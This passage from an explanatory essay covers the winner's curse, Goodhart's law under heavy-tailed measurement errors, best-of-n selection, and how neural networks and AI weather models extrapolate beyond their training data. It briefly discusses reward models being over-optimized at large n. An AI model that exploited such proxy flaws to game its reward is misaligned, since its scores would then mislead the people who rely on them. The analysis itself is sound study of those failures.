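The hybrid method's success at Meta suggests that some treatments there had unusually large effects. It would do worse in the 100-candidate example, where true values are normal. For a score of 3.55 it gives about 2.7, when the right answer is 1.77. Assuming a normal prior can also be a mistake. In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, it performed worse than no correction at all when true effects had heavy enough tails. Even a correct prior isn't enough if a company tests one change many times and analyses only the successful tests, because the prior describes how effects vary between different changes, while repeated tests of one change share the same effect and differ only by luck.

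Conditional inference requires knowing the selection rule and the distribution of the errors, but not a prior on the true values. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe a version in which the analyst finds the true value that would make the winning score typical, given that it had to beat the runner-up. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the winner scores 3. If the runner-up scored 1, the estimate is 2.97, almost the raw score. If the runner-up scored 2.9, the estimate falls to about −3.8, because a candidate truly worth 3 would usually win by more than 0.1. A hybrid version limits how far the estimate can move from the score. With Berman and colleagues' settings, it gives about 0.1 in the second case, which is less absurd but still a drastic correction for a narrow win.

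"The winner's curse" can refer to different gaps, so no single correction is best for every purpose. In the 100-candidate example, the winning score averages 3.55, the winner's true value averages 1.77, and the value of the truly best candidate averages 2.51. The score therefore overestimates the winner's value by 1.77 on average, but the best candidate's value by only 1.04. The difference, about 0.73, is the regret, the value lost by not choosing the best candidate. A correction that gives the right value for the winner underestimates the best candidate by the same 0.73.

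Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 people. Their recommendations for reducing average bias and regret were these:

| True difference, in standard deviations | To estimate the chosen treatment | To estimate the best treatment | To minimise regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Any method |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
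| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

Cross-fitting splits the data in half, picks a winner in each half, measures it on the other half, and averages the two results. The bootstrap estimates the bias by repeating the selection on resampled data. Neither requires an explicit prior, but the table is useful only to someone who already has some idea of how large the true difference is, which past experiments can provide. Berman and colleagues calibrated their simulation to data from an online testing platform, where many treatments had no effect and the rest had small ones. In that simulation, cross-fitting had the least bias for the chosen treatment, and Bayesian shrinkage had the smallest squared error.

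## When does a higher score stop meaning a better case?

In the example of 100 candidates, half of every gain in score is real, however high the score goes. This depends on the errors being normally distributed. With a different error distribution, a higher score can stop being better evidence of a high true value, or even become worse evidence, although the errors look much the same in ordinary cases.

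### One example with three kinds of noise

Suppose that every case is either good, with a true value of 1, or bad, with a true value of 0, and that half of all cases are good. The score is the true value plus independent noise centred on zero. To reach a score of $s$, a good case needs noise of $s-1$ and a bad case needs noise of $s$. If $p$ is the density of the noise, Bayes' rule gives the odds:

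$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid s)}{P(\text{bad}\mid s)} = \frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)}.$$

Everything therefore depends on how much rarer noise of $s$ is than noise one unit smaller. Take three symmetric curves of unit scale: the normal, with density proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}$; the Laplace, proportional to $e^{-|x|}$; and the Cauchy, proportional to $1/(1+x^2)$. The odds are $e^{s-1/2}$ for the normal, $e$ for the Laplace at any score of 1 or more, and $(1+s^2)/(1+(s-1)^2)$ for the Cauchy. As probabilities that the case is good, they are:

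| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 67% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 50.5% |

With Cauchy noise, the chance that a case is good peaks at 72%, at a score of about 1.6, then falls back toward the 50% it was before seeing the score. A score of 10 requires noise of 10 if the case is bad and noise of 9 if it is good. With normal noise, 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as 10, so the case is almost certainly good. The ratio is 2.7 with Laplace noise and only 1.2 with Cauchy noise, so under Cauchy noise a score of 10 is hardly any evidence that the case is good.

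Changing the scale of the noise doesn't change this pattern. Cauchy noise with a tenth of the scale gives a much better score in ordinary use, since the chance that a case is good peaks at 99%, but that chance still falls to 55% at a score of 10. Normal noise with ten times the scale gives a poor score, and a case that scores 10 has only a 52% chance of being good, but the chance rises to 99% at a score of 500. For Laplace noise, the scale sets the ceiling on this chance, which is 88% at half the scale and 62% at double.

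People often reason this way without the mathematics. In an online experiment, Cunningham (2024) notes in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, a measured effect of +2% ± 1% is persuasive, but one of +50% ± 1% suggests a set-up mistake. Sampling noise in such a test is close to normal, while set-up mistakes have a much heavier tail. Cunningham's general rule is that when an outcome is the sum of two parts, belief about the thinner-tailed part first rises and then falls as the outcome grows. This rule is too broad, because in the Laplace column the chance levels off and never falls.

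Cunningham also derives a test from Tweedie's formula. Suppose the true values are normal with variance $\tau^2$ and the errors are independent of them but have any shape. Applying the formula with the roles of true value and error exchanged shows that the expected true value at a given score is the population average minus $\tau^2$ times the slope of the logarithm of the score density. The expected true value therefore falls as the score rises wherever that logarithm curves upward. In principle, someone who knew only that the true values were normal could use a histogram of scores to find where this happens.

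### The general results

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about selecting every case whose score exceeds a threshold $t$. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Both theorems assume that the true value $T$ has a finite average and the error $E$ is independent of $T$.

Theorem 6 is the reassuring one. It applies when true values have no upper limit and the error tail falls so fast that

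$$\frac{P(E>t+1)}{P(E>t)} \to 0,$$

as it does for normal errors. The average true value of the selected cases then grows without limit as $t$ rises. The proof picks any level $c$ and compares cases below $c$ with cases above $c+1$. A case below $c$ needs an error of more than $t-c$ to pass the threshold, while a case above $c+1$ can pass with an error one unit smaller. As $t$ rises, the larger error becomes negligibly rare compared with the smaller one, so cases below $c$ disappear from the selection. Since $c$ can be any number, the average has no ceiling.

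Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It requires the errors to be subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. It also requires the tail of the true values to be lighter than that of the errors by more than a factor of $t$:

$$\frac{t^{p}\,P(T>t)}{P(E>t)} \to 0 \quad \text{for some } p>1.$$

Under these conditions, the average true value of the selected cases returns to the population average, so selection achieves nothing. The proof groups the cases that pass a high threshold by the size of their true value. Very large true values are too rare to matter, and so are fairly large true values combined with fairly large errors. Almost all the selected cases therefore have an ordinary true value and an enormous error. The tail of the error distribution is so flat at that distance that a slightly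 higher true value barely changes the chance of passing, so the true values of the selected cases look like those of the population as a whole.

Exponential tails fall between the two theorems, because the chance of exceeding $t+1$ is then a fixed fraction of the chance of exceeding $t$. Laplace noise counts as light-tailed, so light tails alone don't guarantee that higher scores keep bringing better cases. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, put all three possibilities into one framework for true values that lie within fixed limits. They use the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls, $-\frac{d}{dt}\log p(t)$, and call its limit for large errors $\lambda_\star$. As the score rises, the expected true value tends to

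$$\frac{E[T e^{\lambda_\star T}]}{E[e^{\lambda_\star T}]},$$

which is the population average after each case receives a weight of $e^{\lambda_\star T}$. Their three regimes are these:

| Limit $\lambda_\star$ | Typical errors | Expected true value at extreme scores | In the 0-or-1 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Normal | The highest possible | 100% |
| Positive and finite | Laplace, logistic | A level between the average and the highest | 73% |
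| Zero | Student-t, Pareto, log-normal | The population average | 50% |

Gui and colleagues also show that a higher score is guaranteed never to be worse evidence, whatever the true values are, if and only if the logarithm of the error density never curves upward. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition. For any error that doesn't, there is some pair of possible true values for which the expected true value falls as the score rises.

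Heavy-tailed errors can stop a higher score from meaning a better case, even when the errors are small on average. Kwa and colleagues simulated picking the highest-scoring of n candidates (best-of-n). The true values had twice the standard deviation of the errors, which makes the correlation between score and true value about 0.89. With normal errors, the true value of the selected candidate kept rising up to the largest n they tried, 65,536. With log-normal or Student-t errors, it rose and then fell. The decline began somewhere around n = 100 to 1,000 in five of the six combinations of true-value and error distributions. In the sixth, the true values were also fairly heavy-tailed, and the peak came much later, near the top of the range.

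Scientific measurements suggest that heavy-tailed errors are common. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity. If the errors were normal and the stated uncertainties correct, about 6 pairs in 10 million would differ by more than 5 times their combined stated uncertainty. The actual shares were 2.0% in medicine, 2.4% in particle physics, 3.3% in nuclear physics and 12% in comparisons between laboratories. Student-t distributions with very heavy tails fitted the differences far better than a normal distribution did.

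Such errors can come from a cause that nobody thought to check. For years, electric trains near the Large Electron Positron collider sent stray currents through its vacuum pipe and disturbed measurements of a particle's mass. Some of the excess in Bailey's data may instead arise because researchers understate their uncertainties by varying amounts, but the effect is the same for a reader who has only the stated uncertainty.

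### When extreme scores need almost no discount

Swapping the true value and the error in Theorem 5 gives the favourable case. If the true values have the heavier tail by the same margin, the average error among extreme scores approaches zero, its average across all scores. For example, if true values follow a Cauchy distribution and errors a normal one, both with unit scale, a score of 10 implies an expected true value of about 9.8, compared with 5 if the true values were also normal.

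A commenter on *How much do you believe your results*, Eric Neyman's post on judging experiments, argues against heavy discounting because, if the best intervention is 10 standard deviations better than the average one, normally distributed errors of ordinary size hardly affect the estimate of its quality. This is right if the errors are normally distributed. But a mistake in the data could also produce an estimate of 10 standard deviations, so how much to discount it depends on whether mistakes that large are rarer than interventions that good.

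When true values and errors have equally heavy tails, the average true value for a given score is misleading. If both follow a standard Cauchy distribution, a score of 20 implies an expected true value of 10, by symmetry. Yet a true value near 0 or near 20 is about 25 times as likely as one near 10. The score is probably almost all true value or almost all error, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

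Statisticians have used this behaviour deliberately. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) reports that Bruno de Finetti first noticed in 1961 that a Bayesian analysis with heavy-tailed distributions can discount outliers automatically, and that Philip Dawid worked out conditions for this in 1973. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) explains that analysts can also settle a conflict between the data and prior information by choosing distributions that let the more credible source prevail. An analyst who assumes heavy-tailed errors and normal true values has decided in advance to disbelieve very extreme scores, and one who assumes the opposite has decided to believe them. The extreme tail usually has too little data to show which assumption is right.

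### Errors that depend on the true value

Selecting cases by score can do worse than chance only if errors depend on true values. If errors are independent of true values, a higher true value can only make it easier to pass a threshold, so the cases that pass may be no better on average than the population, but they can't be worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

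Some kinds of dependence are mild. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analysed true values and errors that are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Far into the tail, the average true value of cases scoring above $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

This grows with $m$ whenever the true values vary more than the errors, so dependence between them changes the size of the discount but not its direction. If the errors vary more than the true values and are strongly negatively correlated with them, $a+c$ can be negative, and higher scores then mean worse cases. This fault is easy to detect because it also makes the score misleading in ordinary cases.

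A weak correlation between score and true value among top candidates doesn't show that the score has stopped working. In the same analysis, that correlation goes to zero as the selection threshold rises, even while the average true value of the selected cases keeps growing. For example, if true values and errors are independent and normal, each with variance 1, the correlation among cases scoring above 10 is about 0.13, but their average true value is more than 5.

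Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that Theorem 6 needs independence. True values follow the standard normal distribution. Cases with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other cases have no error. The errors average zero at every true value and are light-tailed. But an error-free case can score above 10 only if its true value is above 10, which has a probability of less than 1 in $10^{23}$. A case with a true value of 1 needs only an error above 9, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. Nearly all scores this high therefore belong to cases with true values between −1 and 1.

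Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value of the selected cases tends to 0. The limit is 1, because among the cases with errors, a higher true value still makes an extreme score easier to reach. The counterexample still works, since under Theorem 6 the average would grow without limit. If the cases with errors are instead those with true values between −2 and −1, the limit is −1, and selecting the highest scores is worse than picking at random.

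Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normal errors whose spread varies with the true value. As the score rises, the expected true value tends to whichever true value has the noisiest scores. In the 0-or-1 example, if the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 for good cases and 2 for bad ones, the chance that a case is good peaks at 70%, at a score of 1.3. It falls below 50% at a score of about 2.85, and to 14% at 4 and 1.5% at 5. A score of 5 requires an error of 4 standard deviations for a good case but only 2.5 for a bad one.

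This kind of dependence is plausible when a flaw in the score gives some bad cases high scores, because those cases have low true values and large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why reward models can be over-optimized even if their errors are light-tailed.

How soon the trouble starts depends heavily on the difference in spread. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If correct answers score higher on average by $d$, but incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation, $\sigma_w$ against $\sigma_c$, the two top scores draw level at roughly

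$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With $d=1$ and $\sigma_c=1$, this gives about 7 answers if $\sigma_w$ is 1.5 and about 3,000 if it is 1.25. The formula is crude at these sizes. If half the answers are correct, the average top scores of correct and wrong answers become equal at about 55 and 40,000 answers instead. In both calculations, halving the extra spread means the problem appears at a number of answers that few people would try, rather than one they use routinely.

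At small n, the success of best-of-n depends on whether a correct answer usually scores higher than an incorrect one. A reward model can therefore do well on pairwise comparisons and still fail at large n. In simulations by Gui and colleagues where the worst cases had the noisiest scores, one score ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but best-of-n performance peaked at n = 32 and had lost much of its gain by n = 512.

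### Which percentiles best-of-n depends on

A short formula connects these results to n. Give each candidate a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of the population with lower scores, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of cases at that percentile. A candidate at percentile $u$ wins if the other $n-1$ candidates all fall below it. If the candidates are independent draws and ties don't occur, this has probability $u^{n-1}$. Percentiles are spread evenly over the population by definition, and any of the n candidates could be the winner, so the winner's percentile has density $nu^{n-1}$. The winner's average true value is therefore

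$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du.$$

At n = 1, the selected candidate is equally likely to come from any percentile. As n grows, the highest-scoring of the n candidates is more likely to come from the top percentiles. It lies above the 99th percentile with probability $1-0.99^n$, which is 47% at n = 64, although only 1% of all candidates score that high.

For the 0-or-1 example, the formula gives these chances that the winner is good:

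| Candidates | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 76% | 71% | 63% |
| 64 | 92% | 73% | 52% |

With Cauchy noise, n = 5 is best, and best-of-64 loses nearly all the benefit. Gui and colleagues found best values of 11 for Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom and 22 to 24 for the lighter-tailed version with 5 degrees. Tripling the noise scale hardly changed these values. In another set of simulations, where the true values were spread evenly over a range, making the score more accurate delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. For one heavy-tailed error distribution, raising the correlation between score and true value from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32.

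The formula also shows what must go wrong for a larger n to hurt. Adding one more candidate changes the winner's average true value by

$$V_{n+1}-V_n = \int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

A new candidate changes the selection only if it scores higher than the current best. The factor $u^n(1-u)$ weights the change in $Q$ at percentile $u$ by the chance that the current best scores below $u$ and the new candidate scores above it. If $Q$ never falls, no term is negative, so adding candidates never lowers $V_n$. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, Gui and colleagues prove that $V_n$ either does the same or falls from the start. In that case, once adding a candidate no longer raises $V_n$, no larger $n$ will do better.

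### Why no finite sample can certify the far tail

Suppose two scores have identical curves $Q$ up to the 99.9th percentile and completely different ones above it. If true values lie between 0 and 1, their best-of-n results can differ by at most $1-0.999^n$, which is 1 percentage point at n = 10, 6 at n = 64 and 63 at n = 1,000. A test with small n could hardly distinguish the two scores, even if one of them is useless at large n.

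Rare faults in the noise are enough to produce such a difference. In the 0-or-1 example, suppose the noise is standard normal, except that one error in a thousand comes from a Cauchy distribution. The chance that a case is good rises to about 97% at a score of 4.25, much as it would with purely normal noise, but then falls to 61% at a score of 6 and 55% at 10. With purely normal noise, it would be 99.6% at a score of 6.

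Only about one score in 17,000 exceeds 6, so a test on 1,000 cases has a 94% chance of containing no score that high. Picking the best of 64 candidates would also look fine, losing less than half a percentage point. With a million candidates, the top scorer would be good only about half the time, because nearly every score that high would come from a Cauchy error.

A larger sample would catch this fault, but not one that is rarer still. A fault that affects one case in $100K$ has about a 99% chance of not appearing in a sample of $K$ cases. If its errors are heavy-tailed and the others are not, it accounts for nearly all sufficiently extreme scores, however rare it is. Gui and colleagues formalize this by showing that for any finite n, there is a score that behaves almost exactly like a reliable one up to that n, but whose winners eventually become no better than average as n grows.

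We can rule out such a fault only if we know how the errors arise. In the 0-or-1 example, if a mechanism guarantees that no error exceeds 2, any score above 2 must come from a good case. Without such knowledge, a curve still rising at the largest n tested is evidence only up to that n.

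## What does a learned model do outside the range of its data?

Outside the range of its training data, a model's predictions follow from its mathematical form, so the size of the error depends on that form. Within the range, the data keep a well-fitted model close to the truth.

Suppose several models learn $y=x^2$ from a very large number of exact examples with $x$ between −1 and 1, and all of them fit almost perfectly there. At $x=3$ the true value is 9, and they predict:

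| Model | How it continues outside the data | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Flat, at its last value | about 1 |
| Network of ReLU units | Straight, at its last slope | about 5 |
| Model that reverts to the average outcome | Back toward the average of $y$ | about 0.33 |
| Quadratic | As a parabola | 9 |
| Quartic, accurate to within 0.01 inside the range | As a fourth-degree curve | anywhere from 3.2 to 14.8 |

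A model might be trained on data from $y = x^2$ with $x$ between −1 and 1. A decision tree divides this range into intervals and predicts the average outcome in each, so it makes the same prediction for every $x$ beyond the last division. A model that continues in a straight line from $x = 1$, where the curve has a height of 1 and a slope of 2, predicts 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at $x = 3$, but the true value is 9. The quartic $x^2+0.01(8x^4-8x^2+1)$ stays within 0.01 of the truth between −1 and 1, but at $x = 3$ it is too high by about 5.8.

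More test cases from the same range would not show which model to trust, because all five do well there. The quadratic is the most accurate outside that range only because the true curve is quadratic. If the true curve levelled off at $x=1$, the tree would be right. The error of the straight continuation also grows with distance from the data. It is $(x-1)^2$, which is 0.01 at $x=1.1$ but 4 at $x=3$.

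### Why many networks continue in a straight line

A ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. A network of these units computes a function made of straight pieces. The function has finitely many bends, so it is straight beyond the last one, but in principle some bends could lie far outside the data.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that, for extremely wide trained two-layer networks, the slope of the predictions along any line out from the origin approaches a constant. The difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In their experiments, which also covered deeper and narrower networks, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variance in predictions outside the training range.

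These networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear functions if the training data extended in every direction from the origin, but could fail if one input had been constant during training. Two-layer networks whose units squared their inputs extrapolated a quadratic correctly, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers.

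Xu and colleagues used this to explain why some neural networks that operate on graphs can solve much larger problems than those they trained on. For example, finding the shortest route through a network of roads involves repeatedly adding distances and taking the minimum. If the designer builds the minimum into the model, the model only has to learn the additions, which are linear.

Later work shows that behavior outside the data depends heavily on the network's architecture. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that the theorem covers only ReLU units. When measured, a network of GELU units, a smoother relative, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens on one side and rises on the other. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that an infinitely wide network stays bounded if it includes one layer norm, a step that rescales a layer's values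 to a standard size. According to *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), predictions outside the data can follow a curve of higher degree in polynomial networks, which multiply their internal values together.

Flat continuation is also common. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs moved away from the training data, predictions often converged to a constant, close to the best guess without seeing the input. In the example above, that guess is 0.33. Such a model gives unremarkable predictions for the most unusual cases, so the predictions alone would not reveal that a case is unusual.

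### What "outside the data" means with many inputs

With one input, the training range is an interval. With many inputs, it is usually defined as the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of training cases. A prediction counts as interpolation if its input lies inside the hull and as extrapolation if it lies outside.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that by this definition models with many inputs extrapolate almost all the time. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. This is because a case with many features is likely to be unusual in at least one of them. With 1,000 independent features and 1,000 training cases, a new case has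 an 86% chance of falling outside the training range on at least one feature.

Image classifiers work well on images outside the convex hull of their training data, so Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull can't be much of a warning. Other studies differ mainly in where they measure. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), published earlier the same year, found that every test image in a standard collection lay outside the hull of the training images, but not very far outside. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, examined the last hidden layer, where the network has already turned the image into features useful for its task. Most test images lay inside the hull there, and closeness to training cases predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. However,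 *Over-parameterization* (2022) found substantial extrapolation even in a space of 64 learned features.

A more useful distinction is between a new magnitude, such as a temperature higher than any in the data, and a new combination of familiar features. In an example from Xu and colleagues, every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, so a camel on grass is a new combination.

New combinations of inputs can cause large errors even when no single input is extreme. Suppose the true relationship is $y=a+b$, but $a$ and $b$ are equal in every training case, so the rule $y=2a$ fits perfectly. For $a=1$ and $b=-1$, the rule predicts 2 when the true value is 0. Avoiding this error requires knowing how the features combine, whereas predicting at a new magnitude requires knowing how the curve continues. Bradley's polygenic score, for instance, relied on the assumption that the effects of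 familiar genetic variants add up.

### An experiment with missing storms

Weather forecasting provides the best-controlled test, because researchers can remove one kind of event from the training data and test the model on real examples of it. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. They predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead and repeat the step to forecast further ahead.

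Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), trained 25 copies of the AI weather model FourCastNet, five on each of five versions of the data. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so for one version they removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly every moment with a cyclone of Category 3 or higher. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

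| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | Pressure barely below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean basin | Storms in that basin strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

When a forecast began after a storm had passed the 988 hPa limit, the models trained without strong storms predicted that the storm would weaken. But they were as good as the others at predicting global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong ones, so checking only those predictions would not have revealed the fault.

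Many storms outside the tropics with pressure below 988 hPa remained in the training data. They did not help the models predict strong tropical storms, probably because they draw their energy from a different process and their winds relate differently to pressure. Strong tropical storms in another ocean did help. The models could generalize from strong tropical storms in one ocean to those in another, but not from weaker tropical storms to stronger ones.

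The evidence for transfer between oceans is weaker than the evidence for the failure. The Atlantic accounted for only about 9% of the removed storms, so models trained without Atlantic storms still had nearly all the others to learn from. The Western Pacific, with 51%, was a harder test. Models trained without its storms matched those trained on all the data for 3 of 13 storms. The AI model GraphCast's good prediction of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 also suggests transfer between regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* explains this prediction by similar events in other regions.

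### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real records, defined as values more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though many came from neighbouring places during the same event. The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had smaller errors over all weather than HRES, a leading physics-based forecast, but HRES did better on records at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions had a soft cap.

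But even the best possible forecast falls further short of more extreme outcomes, as in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, so growing errors are weak evidence of a cap. This doesn't explain why HRES did better. Nor does the fact that HRES is a single simulated future rather than an average, because a single random draw from the best forecaster's distribution would fall short by the same amount on average. HRES must have used better information, had a stronger tendency to predict extremes, or benefited from the choice of data used as the truth.

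For temperature, the result depends heavily on which data are treated as the truth. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against its own starting data. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) checked forecasts for 2020 from all four models against the same data. Two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the truth, and HRES had smaller errors when its own starting data were. On observed wind records, HRES did better with either, so the case for a real weakness in the AI models is stronger for wind than for temperature.

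HRES also predicts more extremes. Zhang is a co-author of a later comparison for 2022, by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which counted misses and false alarms up to ten days ahead:

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false | Wind records missed | Wind-record forecasts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
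| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

HRES forecast about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred. It generally ranked first on a measure that ignores false alarms, while Aurora generally ranked first on one that penalises them more than misses. Biegert and colleagues found that the models carried roughly the same amount of information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Most of the difference came from calibration, which users can often correct using past errors.

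Newer AI systems, which produce ensembles, do better. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with the physics-based IFS ensemble in 2022. They used a score that compares the forecast distribution above a threshold with what happened, and averaged it over all cases so that false alarms counted. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat the IFS by 18–34% at the old heat record and by 34–41% at the old cold record. When the threshold was moved further out by twice the usual year-to-year variation in a month's extremes, the advantage rose to 55–62% for heat and ranged from 20% to 42% for cold. For wind, three systems were 16–19% better than the IFS at the old record, but the fourth, a small model, was 29% worse.

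The heat result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 observed cases lay beyond the furthest heat threshold. The IFS had predicted such cases about eight times too often, and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, the full forecast distribution of WeatherNext 2, one of the AI systems, had an 18% larger error than the IFS. The cold result is better evidence because all four AI systems had smaller errors above the threshold than the IFS on the cold extremes that occurred.

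*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* reports that, for heat records forecast 12 hours to five days ahead, the average of the AI ensembles had a root mean squared error of 1.4–2.9°C, compared with 2.8–4.1°C for the IFS. But a simple statistical correction, fitted to the IFS's errors in 2018 and 2019, brought the IFS's error down to the same level. Much of the gap was therefore due to ordinary bias rather than a difference in ability to extrapolate.

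A local record is also a weaker test than removing all strong storms from the training data. London broke its heat record in July 2022, but the models had learned from many hotter places where that temperature would have been unremarkable. Most such records are probably new combinations of place and weather, which AI models handle fairly well. Sun and colleagues tested storms stronger than any in the training data, though only with FourCastNet, an older model.

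Strong cyclones are still difficult for some newer systems. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the IFS for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak. This may be partly because ERA5, which it was trained on, understates the strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on a database of historical cyclones, predicts intensity, position and size about a day further ahead than leading operational models.

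### What has to be assumed

Extrapolation requires an assumption that the data inside the range can't fully confirm. In the $x^2$ example, the data establish that the curve has a value of 1 and a slope of 2 at $x=1$. Adding assumptions narrows the possible values at $x=3$:

| Assumption about the curve beyond 1 | Possible values at 3 |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| It never falls | 1 or more |
| Its slope never decreases | 5 or more |
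| Its slope never decreases, and increases by at most 2 per unit of $x$ | 5 to 9 |
| It continues as the same quadratic | 9 |

Assumptions about shape are often believable, but assuming that the curve never falls, or that its slope never decreases, gives only a lower limit. Also knowing how fast the slope can increase gives an upper limit. The last assumption in the table is a known law, which gives an exact answer if it still holds at the new magnitude. Physics-based weather models rely on laws of this kind, since the equations of motion don't change when a record is broken. The models still have to approximate processes too small to simulate, which can bias them even when the equations are right.

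A partial law can also help a model extrapolate. When researchers start an AI weather model in a warmer climate, it tends to drift back toward the climate of its training data. *WIND* (2026) prevents this by fixing the global average temperature and having the model predict the local weather. This method assumes that local weather in a warmer world follows patterns the model has learned. Another proposal is to add storms simulated by physics-based models to the training data. The AI model no longer has to extrapolate, but it inherits any errors in the simulations.

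Smoothness is a weaker assumption than a known law, so it can allow larger errors outside the data. A quadratic that is within 0.01 of the truth between −1 and 1 can be wrong by 0.17 at $x=3$. With an equally close fit, a polynomial of degree 4 can be wrong there by 5.8, and one of degree 8 by about 6,700. Flexible models fit better inside the range, but their tiny errors there can grow much larger outside it. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable extrapolation is possible for sufficiently smooth functions within a limited distance of the data. With few inputs, however, errors shrink much more slowly as the amount of data grows.

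*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) assumes that noise is added to the input, $y=g(x+\eta)$, rather than to the outcome, $y=g(x)+\eta$, as in most regression methods. It also assumes that $g$ always rises or always falls. The noise then pushes some inputs past the edge of the data, and their outcomes show how $g$ behaves there.

Suppose $g(z)=z^2$, the training inputs run from 0.5 to 1, and the noise added to the input is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. At $x=1$, a tenth of outcomes exceed 1.96, which is $g(1.4)$, even though no training input is above 1. Inferring $g(1.4)$ from these outcomes requires knowing that a tenth of the noise exceeds 0.4, which can also be learned from the data. At $x=0.5$, a tenth of outcomes exceed 0.81, which is also the median outcome at $x=0.9$, so the 90th percentile of the noise must be 0.4 above its median.

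Engression uses these links by training a neural network to generate the whole distribution of outcomes for each input. Least-squares regression uses only the average outcome, and quantile regression fits each percentile separately, so both miss these links. If the noise is instead added to the outcome, the links do not exist, and the scatter at $x=1$ contains no information about $g(1.4)$.

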